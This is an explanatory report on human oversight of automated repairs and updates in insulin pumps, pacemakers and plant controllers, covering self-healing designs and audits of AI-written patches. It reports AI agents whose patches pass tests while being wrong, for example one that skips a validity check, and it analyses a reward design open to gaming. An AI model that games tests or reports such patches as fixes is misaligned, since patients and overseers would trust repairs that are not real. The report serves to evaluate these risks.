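# Human oversight of automated repairs and updates in safety-critical devices

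## What are repair and update decisions, and who makes them today?

A safety-critical device is one whose failure can injure or kill, such as an insulin pump, a pacemaker, or the controllers and shutdown systems of a chemical plant. Most such devices now depend on software, which usually changes after the device enters service because engineers discover defects, parts wear out, and attackers find ways in. Responding to each problem means noticing it, finding a remedy, and applying it to a device that a patient or plant crew may be relying on at that moment. People have traditionally taken most of these steps. Software can now take many of them, including writing the remedy, so manufacturers, hospitals and plants have to decide which steps still need a person and what that person should be able to do.

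### Four safety-critical devices

An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin of a person with diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes one model, the Tandem Mobi, as a prescription device for a single patient to use at home that can also carry out commands from separate dosing software. A fault that delivers too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and one that delivers too little can be just as serious. A pacemaker sits in the chest and sends electrical pulses to a heart that would otherwise beat too slowly. Some patients cannot go without it even briefly.

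The two industrial devices often work as a pair. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as valves and motors. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that controllers running a process on their own generally do so with minimal human involvement. An emergency shutdown system backs up the controller. When a reading crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance, the system closes valves or cuts power to bring the process to a safe state, a tested condition that a device can return to when something goes wrong. Engineers often keep the shutdown equipment separate from the ordinary controls so that one failure does not disable both.

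Switching a device off does not always make it safe. According to Abbott's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2017), a letter to doctors about several families of pacemakers, the implants keep pacing the heart at a basic back-up rhythm of 67 beats a minute while they receive new firmware, the software embedded in their hardware. Restarting is a harmless first step in fixing an office computer, but NIST warns that it is usually unacceptable in a plant because many industrial processes run continuously.

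### Repair and update

A repair is an action that restores a device's intended function after a fault, from a restart to a change of code. An update is a change to a device's software, firmware, settings or trained model, whether or not anything has failed. An action can be both, but restarting a frozen controller is only a repair. An update can also add a feature to a working device. For example, Tandem's *Prioritise Your Pump Performance* (2025), a leaflet for pump users, urges them to install new software so that they can give themselves a dose of insulin from a smartphone.

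A patch is an update that corrects a specific defect or security weakness, though definitions vary. *Exploring the Cybersecurity Roles of Manufacturers and Healthcare Organizations* (2025), from Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing security information, uses the term only for fixing vulnerabilities. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) also includes changes that add new capabilities. A hospital's patching record may therefore include changes that only added features.

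The source of a remedy matters more than what people call it. In fixed-menu repair, a device can only choose among actions that its makers tested in advance, such as resetting a component. In new-code repair, software writes a change that did not exist before the fault. The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) draws a similar line, although the agency wrote it for companies that service equipment, not for self-repairing machines. It says that reinstalling the manufacturer's software, returning to a previous configuration and installing manufacturer-authorised updates generally leave a device's performance and safety specifications intact. It treats most other software changes as likely "remanufacturing", a significant change to the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, and whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's obligations.

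The FDA says it is cautious because traditional statistical methods cannot determine the probability of a software failure. This matters most for new-code repair, since newly written code lacks the track record of a reset that engineers have tried thousands of times. A patch counts as new code while the manufacturer is writing it, but by the time a hospital installs it, it has been tested and counts as an item on the menu.

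### From fault to confirmed fix

A repair or update passes through seven steps, whether it takes milliseconds or months. The table shows who usually acts at each step. Software already performs some of these steps, especially the first.

| Step | Clinical device | Industrial device |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Manufacturer, hospital, clinician or patient | Operator, plant engineer or vendor |
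| Diagnose it | Manufacturer, with reports from the hospital | Control engineer, often with the vendor |
| Choose or create a fix | Clinician or hospital technician for a listed action; manufacturer for new code | Plant engineer for a listed action; usually the vendor for new code |
| Test it | Manufacturer | Vendor, then the plant |
| Authorise it | Manufacturer; regulator for some changes; clinician and patient for an implant | Plant owner, advised by control engineers with security and IT staff |
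| Install it | Clinician for a pacemaker; patient for some insulin pumps; hospital or manufacturer for other equipment | Plant engineer or vendor, often in a planned outage |
| Confirm that it worked, or undo it | Clinician or patient for one device; manufacturer across all of them | Operator and plant engineer |

The FDA states in a fact sheet on medical device cybersecurity that manufacturers are responsible for validating every software change. It says that it does no premarket testing itself and does not typically need to review changes made solely to strengthen security. In industrial practice, users do more of the work. NIST calls for both the vendor and the plant to test an update thoroughly, and the owner must often schedule the outage days or weeks ahead.

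Responsibilities also shift as a device ages. In Health-ISAC's sample allocation of tasks, the manufacturer applies patches while it fully supports the device. The hospital takes over patching once the manufacturer has stopped selling the device and declared its end of life. After support ends, there are no more patches to apply, so patching is marked "N/A", but the hospital may keep using the device because it has no affordable replacement.

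Abbott's pacemaker letter describes most of the chain of decisions behind one update. The company had learned that a nearby attacker could, with a highly complex attack, use radio commands to change an implant's settings or stop its pacing. Abbott wrote new firmware and submitted it to local regulators for approval. The decision whether to install it then passed to the clinic. Abbott asked doctors to discuss the risks with each patient at the next regular visit, considering the patient's dependence on pacing, the age of the device and the patient's preference. For patients who depended on pacing, it suggested doing the update at a facility where staff could provide temporary pacing or replace the implant. A company representative loaded the software onto the programmer, the clinic's computer for communicating with implants. The doctor started the download, kept a wand over the implant for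 about three minutes, and then checked that the old settings had returned.

The manufacturer, a regulator, a doctor and a patient could each block the same firmware update, but they were judging different things. The doctor could judge whether the update suited the patient's heart condition, but had no practical way to inspect the firmware.

### Four positions for a person

A veto is only one form of human involvement. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify the forms by cause and effect, based on whether a system can produce its result without the person. Their scheme has four positions that fit repairs well.

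In the first, a person must approve each action before it happens. Baum and Laux call this a gate. Human review, in which a person examines a proposed repair or update and can reject it before it takes effect, normally works this way.

A supervisor with power to intervene can stop or alter a repair that otherwise goes ahead by default. Koen Cobbaert (2021) writes in *Software as a Medical Device*, a handbook for regulatory specialists, that this role requires awareness of the situation, enough time, and a physical or electronic means of taking control. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, similarly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state.

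A gate and a switch can look almost identical on a screen. Baum and Laux point to a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the person is asleep, busy or out of contact, a repair does not happen at level five but goes ahead at level six.

The third position is advance authorisation, in which a person approves a defined class of future changes so that each change needs no separate approval. For example, an engineer may set the limits within which a controller can retune itself. Finally, a person can examine repairs afterwards, by reading logs or auditing a sample. This can lead to better rules or to a rollback, which returns a device to the version it ran before an update, but it cannot prevent the first injury. This position is distinct because the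 repair has already taken effect, and not, as Baum and Laux point out, because of how much time has passed. A weekly meeting that clears changes before they take effect is still oversight before the fact.

No form of oversight is best for every purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, liable to become rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. According to the paper, review of overall performance is workable at high volume but detects harm to individuals late. It recommends layering these forms according to the stakes.

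Layering is possible because automation need not be uniform. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues that designers can automate four functions to different degrees within one system: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Abbott's devices show how the positions combine. The doctor approved each installation and supervised the download, repositioning the wand and trying again if the link broke. Engineers had chosen other responses beforehand: the pacemaker switched to its back-up rhythm, and the programmer withheld the update if it detected a fast heart rate, since the patient might soon need treatment that the update would suspend. Abbott then examined the results across all its patients and prepared a change to the programmer in response.

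### The two errors

Anyone who decides on a repair or update can make a wrong change or make a needed change too late. A wrong change may fail to fix the fault, break something that worked, or treat a fault that never existed. Being too late includes never acting. It also includes a careful reviewer rejecting a good fix, because the device stays faulty until another fix is ready.

In 2017 Abbott estimated from an earlier firmware update that 0.003% of pacemakers, or three in 100,000, would lose all function when updated. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported on about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators over two years. Complications followed 0.032% of them, or about 130 cases, and most were discomfort from the back-up rhythm. About 16 cases involved further surgery. By the end of those two years, only about a quarter of active devices had received the firmware,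 although Abbott and the FDA recommended it for every eligible patient.

It is harder to say whether the other three-quarters were dangerously late. When Abbott announced the firmware, it had received no reports of anyone attacking an implant through this weakness. The company could count the harm from updating, but it could only estimate the harm from waiting, which depended on future attacks. The same imbalance recurs with security patches and can make delay look safer than it is.

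The errors can also compound each other, because waiting for one change can prolong the risk from another. A few defibrillators had an existing hardware condition that could leave them stuck in back-up mode after the update, and some patients had their devices removed as a result. Abbott had new programmer software that would avoid this, but in November 2019 the company was still waiting for regulatory approval, which it expected within months.

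The choice of position affects which error is more likely. A needed repair does not happen if nobody attends to a gate, while a wrong repair goes through if nobody attends to a switch. Better diagnosis and testing can reduce both errors, but moving a person from one position to the other mostly makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

### Why "with or without a human" is too coarse

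Tandem Diabetes Care's *Software Updates Through the Tandem Source Platform* tells users of one insulin pump to connect it to a personal computer by cable and update it themselves. The user starts every installation but cannot examine the code, so the click gives consent but does almost nothing to help find defects. In an emergency shutdown system, nobody approves the shutdown when the pressure rises, but engineers have already chosen the threshold, tested the response and decided what counts as safe. Labelling the pump's update "with a human" and the shutdown "without a human" would therefore misrepresent where people exercise judgement.

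*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) argues that an overseer must be able both to recognise when action is needed and to take it. With repairs, these abilities are often split between different people. The manufacturer understands the code but may not be able to install it, while the doctor or patient can refuse the repair but can't judge it. Adding someone who has only one of these abilities may cause more delay without stopping any more wrong changes.

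Putting a person in the wrong position can add danger. In Cobbaert's example of an eye surgery robot, a person controlling it in real time may be too slow or too poorly informed, and continuous oversight with periodic review of results may protect patients better. The robot could still need an engineer's approval before a software change. A usable description of human oversight has to specify the step it applies to, who is responsible, what that person can see and stop, and what the device does if the person does nothing.

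## How does a device repair itself?

A self-healing system detects a fault, diagnoses it and recovers without a person acting at each step. The term became popular in the early 2000s, decades after engineers began building machines that recover from faults. In *Elements of the Self-Healing System Problem Space*, Koopman (2003) told researchers in the new field not to reinvent ideas from fault-tolerant computing. He also gave them four questions to answer about any design: what counts as an injury, what counts as healing, what information the system lacks, and which injuries are beyond healing. Most devices still rely on the older techniques, and newer designs mainly change how a device chooses among them.

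### Watchdogs and checkpoints

A watchdog timer is a countdown that runs alongside a device's main program, often on a separate circuit. While the program is working, it keeps resetting the countdown. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and triggers a response that engineers chose in advance, usually a restart or a move to a safe state. The timer doesn't diagnose faults, which keeps it simple but limits what it can catch. For example, it won't detect that a program is calculating the wrong dose if the program still resets the countdown on schedule.

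In 2021 a watchdog stopped some of Baxter's Spectrum IQ pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to hospital patients. According to Baxter's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2021), after two customers changed their network and server systems, the pumps accumulated connection errors that overloaded their processors over hours or days. The watchdog then sounded an alarm and put the pumps into a fail-safe mode that stopped every process, including the flow of fluid to the patient. A clinician had to restart the pump and reprogram the infusion because the pump had cleared its settings.

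Baxter wrote that the pumps had detected the condition "as designed". It had no reports of injuries but warned that an interruption could cause serious harm or death, depending on the drug and the patient. It advised hospitals to keep spare pumps ready. The recall covered 130,135 pumps, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2110-2021 Class I Terminated* (2021), a copy of the official record. Baxter also asked customers to call before installing patches on the servers that supported the pumps. A routine security update to a server could therefore interrupt treatment on a pump.

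A much smaller defect can have a similar effect. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Baxter SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pump* (2017) covers 14,362 pumps of an earlier model. A watchdog error could appear when the pump wrote an event log message that exactly filled the memory left at the end of a sector. Restarting the pump does not remove this bug, so the error can return the next time a message fills the remaining space exactly.

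Restarting from a checkpoint avoids some of the disruption. The device saves its working state at intervals, including its settings and its place in the current task, and reloads the last good copy after a fault. With a checkpoint, the Spectrum IQ's users would not have had to program the infusion again. But if the fault corrupted the data before the device saved them, reloading brings the fault back. In devices that act on the body, reloading can also repeat a treatment. If a pump saves a checkpoint, delivers a dose and then crashes, the reloaded state has no record of the dose, and the pump may deliver it again. Making a clinician re-enter the settings is slower, but it forces somebody to look at the patient first.

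### Spare parts, reduced function and the safe state

Redundancy means having more parts than the task needs. If a device has two pressure sensors and they disagree, it can detect a fault but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. With three, it can go with the majority and keep working while someone replaces the one that disagrees. This works well when parts fail independently, as worn sensors usually do, but badly against software defects, because three copies of the same program contain the same bug and will produce the same wrong answer. An implant also has little room or battery power for spares.

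When there is no spare, a device may be able to keep doing its essential task and stop the others. Abbott's pacemakers, for example, have a back-up rhythm, although it can cause discomfort or more serious harm in some patients. An insulin pump that loses its glucose readings can switch to a background rate set by a clinician.

A device's last resort is to enter a safe state. That state is harder to define for a patient on a continuous drug infusion than for a chemical reactor, because stopping the pump prevents an overdose but also withholds the drug. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled physical systems, reports that medical devices often accept false alarms and conservative shutdowns over degraded performance. That makes sense where a wrong dose is more dangerous than a missed one. The Spectrum IQ followed the same policy. Whether the policy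 was right depended on which drug was in the bag, which a watchdog does not measure.

### The monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop

In 2001 IBM began a research programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat without conscious effort. The programme dealt with business computers, so it is only a comparison here, but later self-healing designs for devices borrowed its structure. Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), wrote that the programme was motivated by operator error, which caused about 40% of computer outages. They attributed the errors to the complexity of the systems and the pressure on staff to decide in seconds, not to poor training.

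Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, describe a manager program attached to the thing it manages, which might be a disk, a database or a whole service. The manager runs through four steps and then begins again:

1. **Monitor.** It collects readings and, as IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) puts it in a set of slides, organises them into situations that need analysis.
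2. **Analyse.** It works out whether anything needs to change.
3. **Plan.** It selects an action or a sequence of actions.
4. **Execute.** It carries out the plan through "effectors", the channels by which it can alter the managed part.

All four steps use shared knowledge, such as the system's configuration. The steps form a loop, so each round of monitoring includes the result of the previous repair.

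Kephart and Chess illustrate this with an upgrade that installs five new modules in an accounting system. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then examines the logs and the dependencies between modules, infers that only one of the three caused the faults, and sends a report to a human developer, who debugs that module. In their general account of self-healing, the system compares its diagnosis with a list of known patches, installs the one that fits and tests again. If no patch fits, it alerts a programmer. This is still fixed-menu repair because people write every patch on the list, even though the list is long.

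The more responses a device can choose from, the more diagnosis is useful. If a controller can only restart or call an engineer, it needs just enough analysis to decide between them. Further analysis adds code that can have its own bugs.

A loop can also go wrong by assuming that a repair command has fixed the fault. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), a design for small connected devices, therefore accepts a repair only when three conditions hold. The device must be providing its service within the required limits, the requested configuration must have taken effect, and the readings must show the pattern expected after that kind of repair. Otherwise the controller reassesses, rolls back or moves to a safe state. For example, a sensor might accept a restart command and come back online but keep sending the same frozen reading. To catch this, the controller has to check for fresh, changing readings,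 not just that the command went through.

This kind of automation reduces everyday human error, but Kephart and Chess warn that it greatly magnifies any mistake people make in specifying its goals. A technician who misjudges one pump affects one patient, but an error in the goal that governs every pump's repairs affects every pump and may be hard to trace.

### An insulin pump that resets its own components

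In *Mitigating Cyber–Intrusions in Medical Devices with Agent–Based Self–Healing*, Carreon-Rascon, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written analysis and planning steps with trained software to help an insulin pump survive cyberattacks that disable its parts. The software could only reset a component to its predefined default instructions, not rewrite the pump's instructions. This is still fixed-menu repair, but a neural network now learns when to use each item on the menu.

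One of the system's two networks, the risk network, takes in a window of recent data from all the pump's components and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the pump is under attack or compromised. The researchers trained it on simulated examples that they had labelled as normal or attacked. On examples held back from training, it soon passed 0.9 on the F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

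The control network makes repairs by deciding at each step whether to reset each component. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training took 1,000 episodes, with data arriving every five simulated minutes. The reward depended on how the risk estimate changed from the previous step (rₜ₋₁) to the current one (rₜ), with λ as the smallest change that counted as significant.

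| Change in estimated risk | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Significant fall | rₜ < rₜ₋₁, by more than λ | B |
| Little or no change | difference of λ or less | A |
| Significant rise | rₜ > rₜ₋₁, by more than λ | C |

The constants satisfy B > A > C, so the agent receives the largest reward when the estimated risk drops. A discount factor of 0.99 applies to each five-minute step, so a reward a day away counts for less than 6% of an immediate one.

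For the test, the researchers modeled a pump system in software with six parts: a glucose sensor, a glucose meter, a data hub with a user interface, a controller, the pump, and the infusion set that carries insulin into the body. The simulated patient ate meals with varying amounts of carbohydrate, and the model used differential equations to calculate how food and insulin changed the patient's blood glucose. In each run, a simulated attacker disabled one kind of component. After every successful repair, it could attack again at random at any later five-minute step.

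Each of five attacks was run fifty times with the agent and fifty times without it. "Survival" meant the time until a health-related failure ended the run.

| Component disabled | Mean survival with agent (minutes) | Mean survival without agent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor | 20,165 | 1,652 ± 943 |
| Glucose meter | 20,165 | 1,357 ± 490 |
| Data hub and interface | 20,165 | 1,753 ± 1,304 |
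| Infusion set | 20,165 | 1,796 ± 913 |
| Pump | 20,165 | 1,688 ± 1,083 |

The simulation ended at 20,165 minutes, or about two weeks, and every run with the agent reached the end. Without the agent, the simulated patient lasted between 23 and 30 hours on average.

### What the pump result can support

The experiment shows that repeated resets can keep this simulated patient alive through two weeks of attacks. The agent learned from the risk network's estimates, but the researchers sensibly judged it by what happened to the patient, so an overly low risk estimate alone could not have produced the result.

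The comparison is weak because the only alternative tested was no repair at all. Carreon-Rascon and colleagues did not try a simple rule, such as resetting any component that stops sending data. Every attack disabled a function and every reset restored one, so such a rule might well have reached 20,165 minutes too. That was the maximum score, so the test could not have shown the agent to be better than a rule that also reached it. The researchers leave to future work comparisons with other learning methods and with logistic regression, a simpler statistical technique.

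The experiment also did not include a human responder. In the runs without the agent, the disabled component stayed disabled for about a day while the patient kept eating. A real user might notice an alarm or a missing glucose reading, restart the pump, or inject insulin by hand. Some users would be asleep or too ill to act, and for them an automatic reset could be very valuable. But the experiment cannot show how much safer the agent is than an alarm and a person, which is the comparison needed to decide whether to take people out of the repair.

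The paper gives no false-alarm rate either, and readers cannot calculate one from the F1 score. If software makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and 1% of those decisions lead to a needless reset, the pump will reset needlessly about three times a day. That might be harmless if a reset took a fraction of a second and preserved the patient's settings, but it would be unacceptable if each reset stopped treatment until a clinician intervened, as it did with the Spectrum IQ. The paper does not report how many resets the agent made or how long a reset would interrupt a real pump.

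This makes the reward formula more important. According to the text, the reward penalises unnecessary corrective actions, but the formula contains no term for actions. If the agent resets a healthy component and the estimated risk hardly changes, it receives A, the same reward it would get for leaving the component alone. It also receives A when the estimate stays steadily high, because the formula rewards changes in risk, not its level. Ignoring the small discount, a rise in risk followed by a fall earns C + B, while two steps without a change earn 2A. If C + B is greater than 2A, the agent scores higher when a pump's estimated risk repeatedly rises and falls than when it stays low. The paper gives no values for the three constants, so a reader cannot rule this out.

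A simple correction would be to subtract a penalty for every reset, and a larger one for resetting a component while it is delivering insulin. Someone would still have to set those penalties, which takes clinical judgement about how bad an interruption is compared with an attack. Kephart and Chess warned about magnified mistakes in this kind of goal-setting.

The range of attacks was also narrow. The researchers chose all five in advance, and acknowledge that real threats include attacks over a network, gradual wear and several failures at once. None of the five left a component running with subtly wrong values. Resetting to defaults also doesn't help if the default instructions are defective or a part has worn out. The defaults may not suit every patient, so the researchers suggest that future versions account for the patient's history and condition.

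Their conclusion that tampering with sensors is more dangerous than tampering with the parts that deliver insulin should be treated with some caution. The glucose meter does stand out in the results, but average survival differed by only 36 minutes between disabling the sensor and disabling the pump, while survival varied by roughly a thousand minutes between runs.

To save computing power, Carreon-Rascon and colleagues propose working out the agent's policy on a large computer, loading it into the implant and then adapting it to each patient by further reinforcement learning. The available resets would stay the same, but the software that chooses among them would keep changing. Each change would be an update to a trained model, and after a few months each patient might have a different version.

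### Written rules and a countdown

*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes a different approach, using a demonstration program called OpPic. The example comes from ships and air traffic control, so it serves here as a comparison rather than a case of a medical or industrial device. OpPic shows a user a picture of the surroundings and provides controls for steering a vehicle. Either of two components can supply the picture. The primary one typically combines many sources of data, while the alternate is simpler but less exposed to bad inputs.

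Their main repair is periodic regeneration. On a timer, the system stops a piece of software and restarts it from a clean copy, whether or not anyone has detected a problem. This clears malicious code from memory without the system having to recognise an attack, and it also clears ordinary faults such as memory leaks. It does not fix the vulnerability that let the attacker in, so the attacker may return. However, Finner and colleagues point out that the system can just as easily restart from a patched copy that the vendor has approved. The routine repair is then an update, and the user may see no difference.

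Written rules determine when a component is regenerated. Each rule has an event, a condition and an action. For example, when the alternate component's timer runs out (the event) and the user is relying on the primary component (the condition), the system regenerates the alternate (the action). Each component has a small companion program that checks for such events and applies the rules. An engineer can read all the rules before anyone uses the system and work out what it will do in a given situation, which nobody can do by reading a neural network's weights. However, the rules don't cover situations their writers overlooked.

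Regenerating the primary component while someone is steering by it would be dangerous. Finner and colleagues suggest showing the user a countdown, with buttons to go ahead at once or postpone, and switching smoothly to the alternate before the restart. The restart goes ahead when the countdown ends unless the user postpones it. The user has less control than a full veto would give, because they cannot postpone the restart forever.

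The rules for regeneration have to resolve a conflict. Finner and colleagues want regeneration to become more frequent when an attack seems likely, but they also want to postpone regenerating the alternate component while the user depends on it, because its use suggests that the primary has become unreliable. The system may therefore be least able to tolerate a restart when cleaning is most urgent. Their rules even allow an important radar to keep running although it is probably compromised. The problem is worse for an insulin pump that has only one mechanism for delivering insulin and nothing to switch to.

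TNO's design comes with three levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Mainly keep logs, with no action that could interfere with operations | Manage the system |
| Medium | Make some changes itself, such as limited changes of configuration | Approve several other kinds of action |
| High | Make high-stakes decisions and change its own rules | No intervention required |

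Ganek and Corbi had earlier proposed five levels for business computers. At the third level, the system recommends actions for staff to approve, and at the fourth it acts by itself. TNO's medium level combines the two by letting some actions proceed and holding others for approval. This suits a safety-critical device better than one setting for every action, because restarting a display and restarting a dose controller carry very different risks. Finner and colleagues say that the right level depends on how much risk the owner will accept and possibly on the system's current health, and that organisations may start at a low level and move up.

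OpPic provides less evidence of safety than the insulin pump simulation, though. Finner and colleagues present it as an illustration and report no measurements, so it is unknown how often a regeneration would fail or come at a bad time. TNO's *Autonomous Cyber Resilience*, the institute's page on the wider programme, proposes testing critical systems on "digital twins", detailed software replicas, where deliberately breaking the live system would be too risky. Like the simulated patient, a replica can only reveal problems its builders have managed to reproduce.

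### When the system may write new code

Most of the repairs described so far are manageable because they leave the device in a condition that somebody could have tested beforehand. If an agent can reset any of six components in a pump, there are only 64 possible combinations of resets at each step, and a manufacturer could try every one. TNO's design begins to loosen this limit. Finner and colleagues envisage a slower control loop, possibly run by AI, that rewrites the rules of the fast local one, so the device could take existing actions in new circumstances. Repairs that use newly written code are not limited to conditions that somebody could have tested beforehand.

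Some faults need new software, and a system that could write and test its own patch might considerably shorten the wait for it. Restarting would not have corrected the way Baxter's earlier pump wrote to its log. In the 2021 case, customers could restore their networks and restart their pumps, but the pumps needed new software to cope better with an unstable network. Baxter first wrote to customers in June and later said that it expected the software early in the fourth quarter.

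But testing then has to happen after the fault appears, while the device is broken or running in a reduced mode. Engineers would have hours or days to examine the new patch, and perhaps no time at all if the device installs it without review.

A wrong diagnosis also does more harm when the repair is a patch rather than a reset. If the agent in the pump study misidentifies the faulty component, it resets a healthy part and can try another five minutes later. A patch based on a wrong diagnosis stays in the device and changes how it behaves, even in situations unrelated to the original fault. If the manufacturer distributes the patch, every device of that model gets the same mistake.

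Checking a new patch is also harder than checking a reset. *From Sensors to Silicon* relies on knowing what the readings should look like after each kind of repair. Engineers can record those readings in advance for a reset, but a person or program has to decide what counts as success for a new patch. If the same software writes both the patch and the test, a single mistake can affect both, and the test can miss it. The device can still roll back, but only to the version that had the original fault. It therefore needs a safe state or a reduced mode that works without either version.

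An engineer can approve every repair on a fixed menu by name in advance, but when the software writes new code, the engineer can only approve limits in advance, such as which parts of the program the software may alter and which tests a patch must pass. Whether those limits are enough depends heavily on how often the patches that pass are correct.

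## How often are software-written fixes correct?

Researchers call new-code repair "automated program repair". They usually judge a patch by running tests, and on some benchmarks the best tools of 2026 pass almost every time. When researchers in the studies below read the passing patches or ran harder tests, they found that between under a tenth and about half were wrong, depending on how difficult the defects were and how thoroughly the researchers checked.

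### How automated program repair works

A repair tool first locates the defect using evidence such as a failing test or a crash report. A crash report usually includes a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. The tool then generates candidate changes. Early tools made small changes to the existing code, such as moving the end of a loop by one, and kept the versions that passed more tests. Most current tools use a large language model to search the code, identify a likely cause and write a change.

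The tool then tests each candidate patch, typically by rebuilding the program, replaying the input that caused the crash and running the project's existing tests. If a candidate fails, the tool passes the error messages back to the model, which tries again. The tool accepts either the first candidate that passes or the best of several that pass. If nobody reviews the patch, these checks are the only protection against a bad one.

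### A patch that passes every test and is still wrong

Suppose an insulin pump must block any dose that would bring the four-hour total above 15 units. The pump keeps a running total in memory, which a battery change clears, and a bug then makes it block every dose. A user reports that the pump would not deliver 4 units after a battery change, and engineers turn the report into a new test.

The repair tool finds the line that compares the total with the limit and adds a condition that skips the check if there is no total. A correct patch would reload the total from the pump's permanent log before the check.

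| Situation | Correct response | Response with the tool's patch | Covered by a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units requested, 5 already delivered | Deliver | Deliver | Yes |
| 12 units requested, 5 already delivered | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| 4 units requested after a battery change, 5 in the log | Deliver | Deliver | Yes, the new test |
| 12 units requested after a battery change, 5 in the log | Refuse | Deliver | No |

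The patch passes all three tests. But after a battery change, the pump will now deliver 12 units, or 40, regardless of how much insulin the patient has already had. The original bug withheld insulin, and the patch makes an overdose possible.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a real patch with the same flaw. SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain setting switched off. An AI agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now also accepted points that had imaginary coordinates.

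Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available checks. A correct patch must also remove the cause of the fault and preserve everything the program is supposed to do. More tests make it more likely that a plausible patch is correct, but they rarely guarantee it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass every replay of known bad inputs while the defect remains reachable by another path through the program.

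### Audits of ordinary bug fixes

Wang and colleagues studied three AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. By the benchmark's own count, the agents had solved between 53% and 62% of the problems. For each problem, however, the benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

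Wang and colleagues then generated new tests to expose differences between each agent's patch and the human one, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference is not always an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They found 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, though the true share could be considerably higher because so many cases were unsettled.

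For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. After adjusting for inconsistency between reviewers, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Some rejections concerned only coding style, so this figure is not an error rate. The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already accepted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism.

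Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI notes that developers often write a test to validate one specific change, so the test may reject a different but equally good solution. This seems to be the rarer problem, since METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair security defects without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 defects. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the defects and patched 43, or 68% of those planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 defects that the organisers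 had not planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so a manufacturer using one of the systems should expect less. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts several kinds of success as a task: demonstrating a defect, patching it, judging a warning from another tool, or linking such results together. The price of a correct patch is therefore unknown.

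The organisers examined the submitted patches by hand after the competition, so passing the automatic checks was not enough to score (*PatchIsland*, 2026). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the results, puts the share of wrong patches at 16–21% for the two highest-scoring teams. Two other teams had far more rejections, mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two problems. One team had no patches rejected, perhaps because it filtered them strictly, running five minutes of automated attacks on each patched program, or perhaps because of the particular defects it patched.

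For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 63 defects to two simpler agents, along with inputs that triggered each one. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of them (38%) wrong. For a minimal repair agent, the figure was 26 of 57 (46%). The more accurate competition systems used additional checks, such as replaying several crash inputs or using a model to criticise the patch. These checks probably helped, but the researchers did not test them separately.

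The repair systems also broke down. One program, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which may be why two of the leading teams' systems stopped scoring partway through. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to reliability rather than skill at finding or fixing defects. A device that depends on software-written repairs would need a plan for when the repair software fails.

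### Repair agents in 2026

In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of the winning team later gave the same 63 defects to ten combinations of agent and model that were current in February 2026, and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 defects (71%), up from 33 (52%) for Claude Code with the 2025 model. About 20% of the best combinations' passing patches were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the least reliable. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

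Team Atlanta also sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of error. Some patches belong to more than one type.

| Error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
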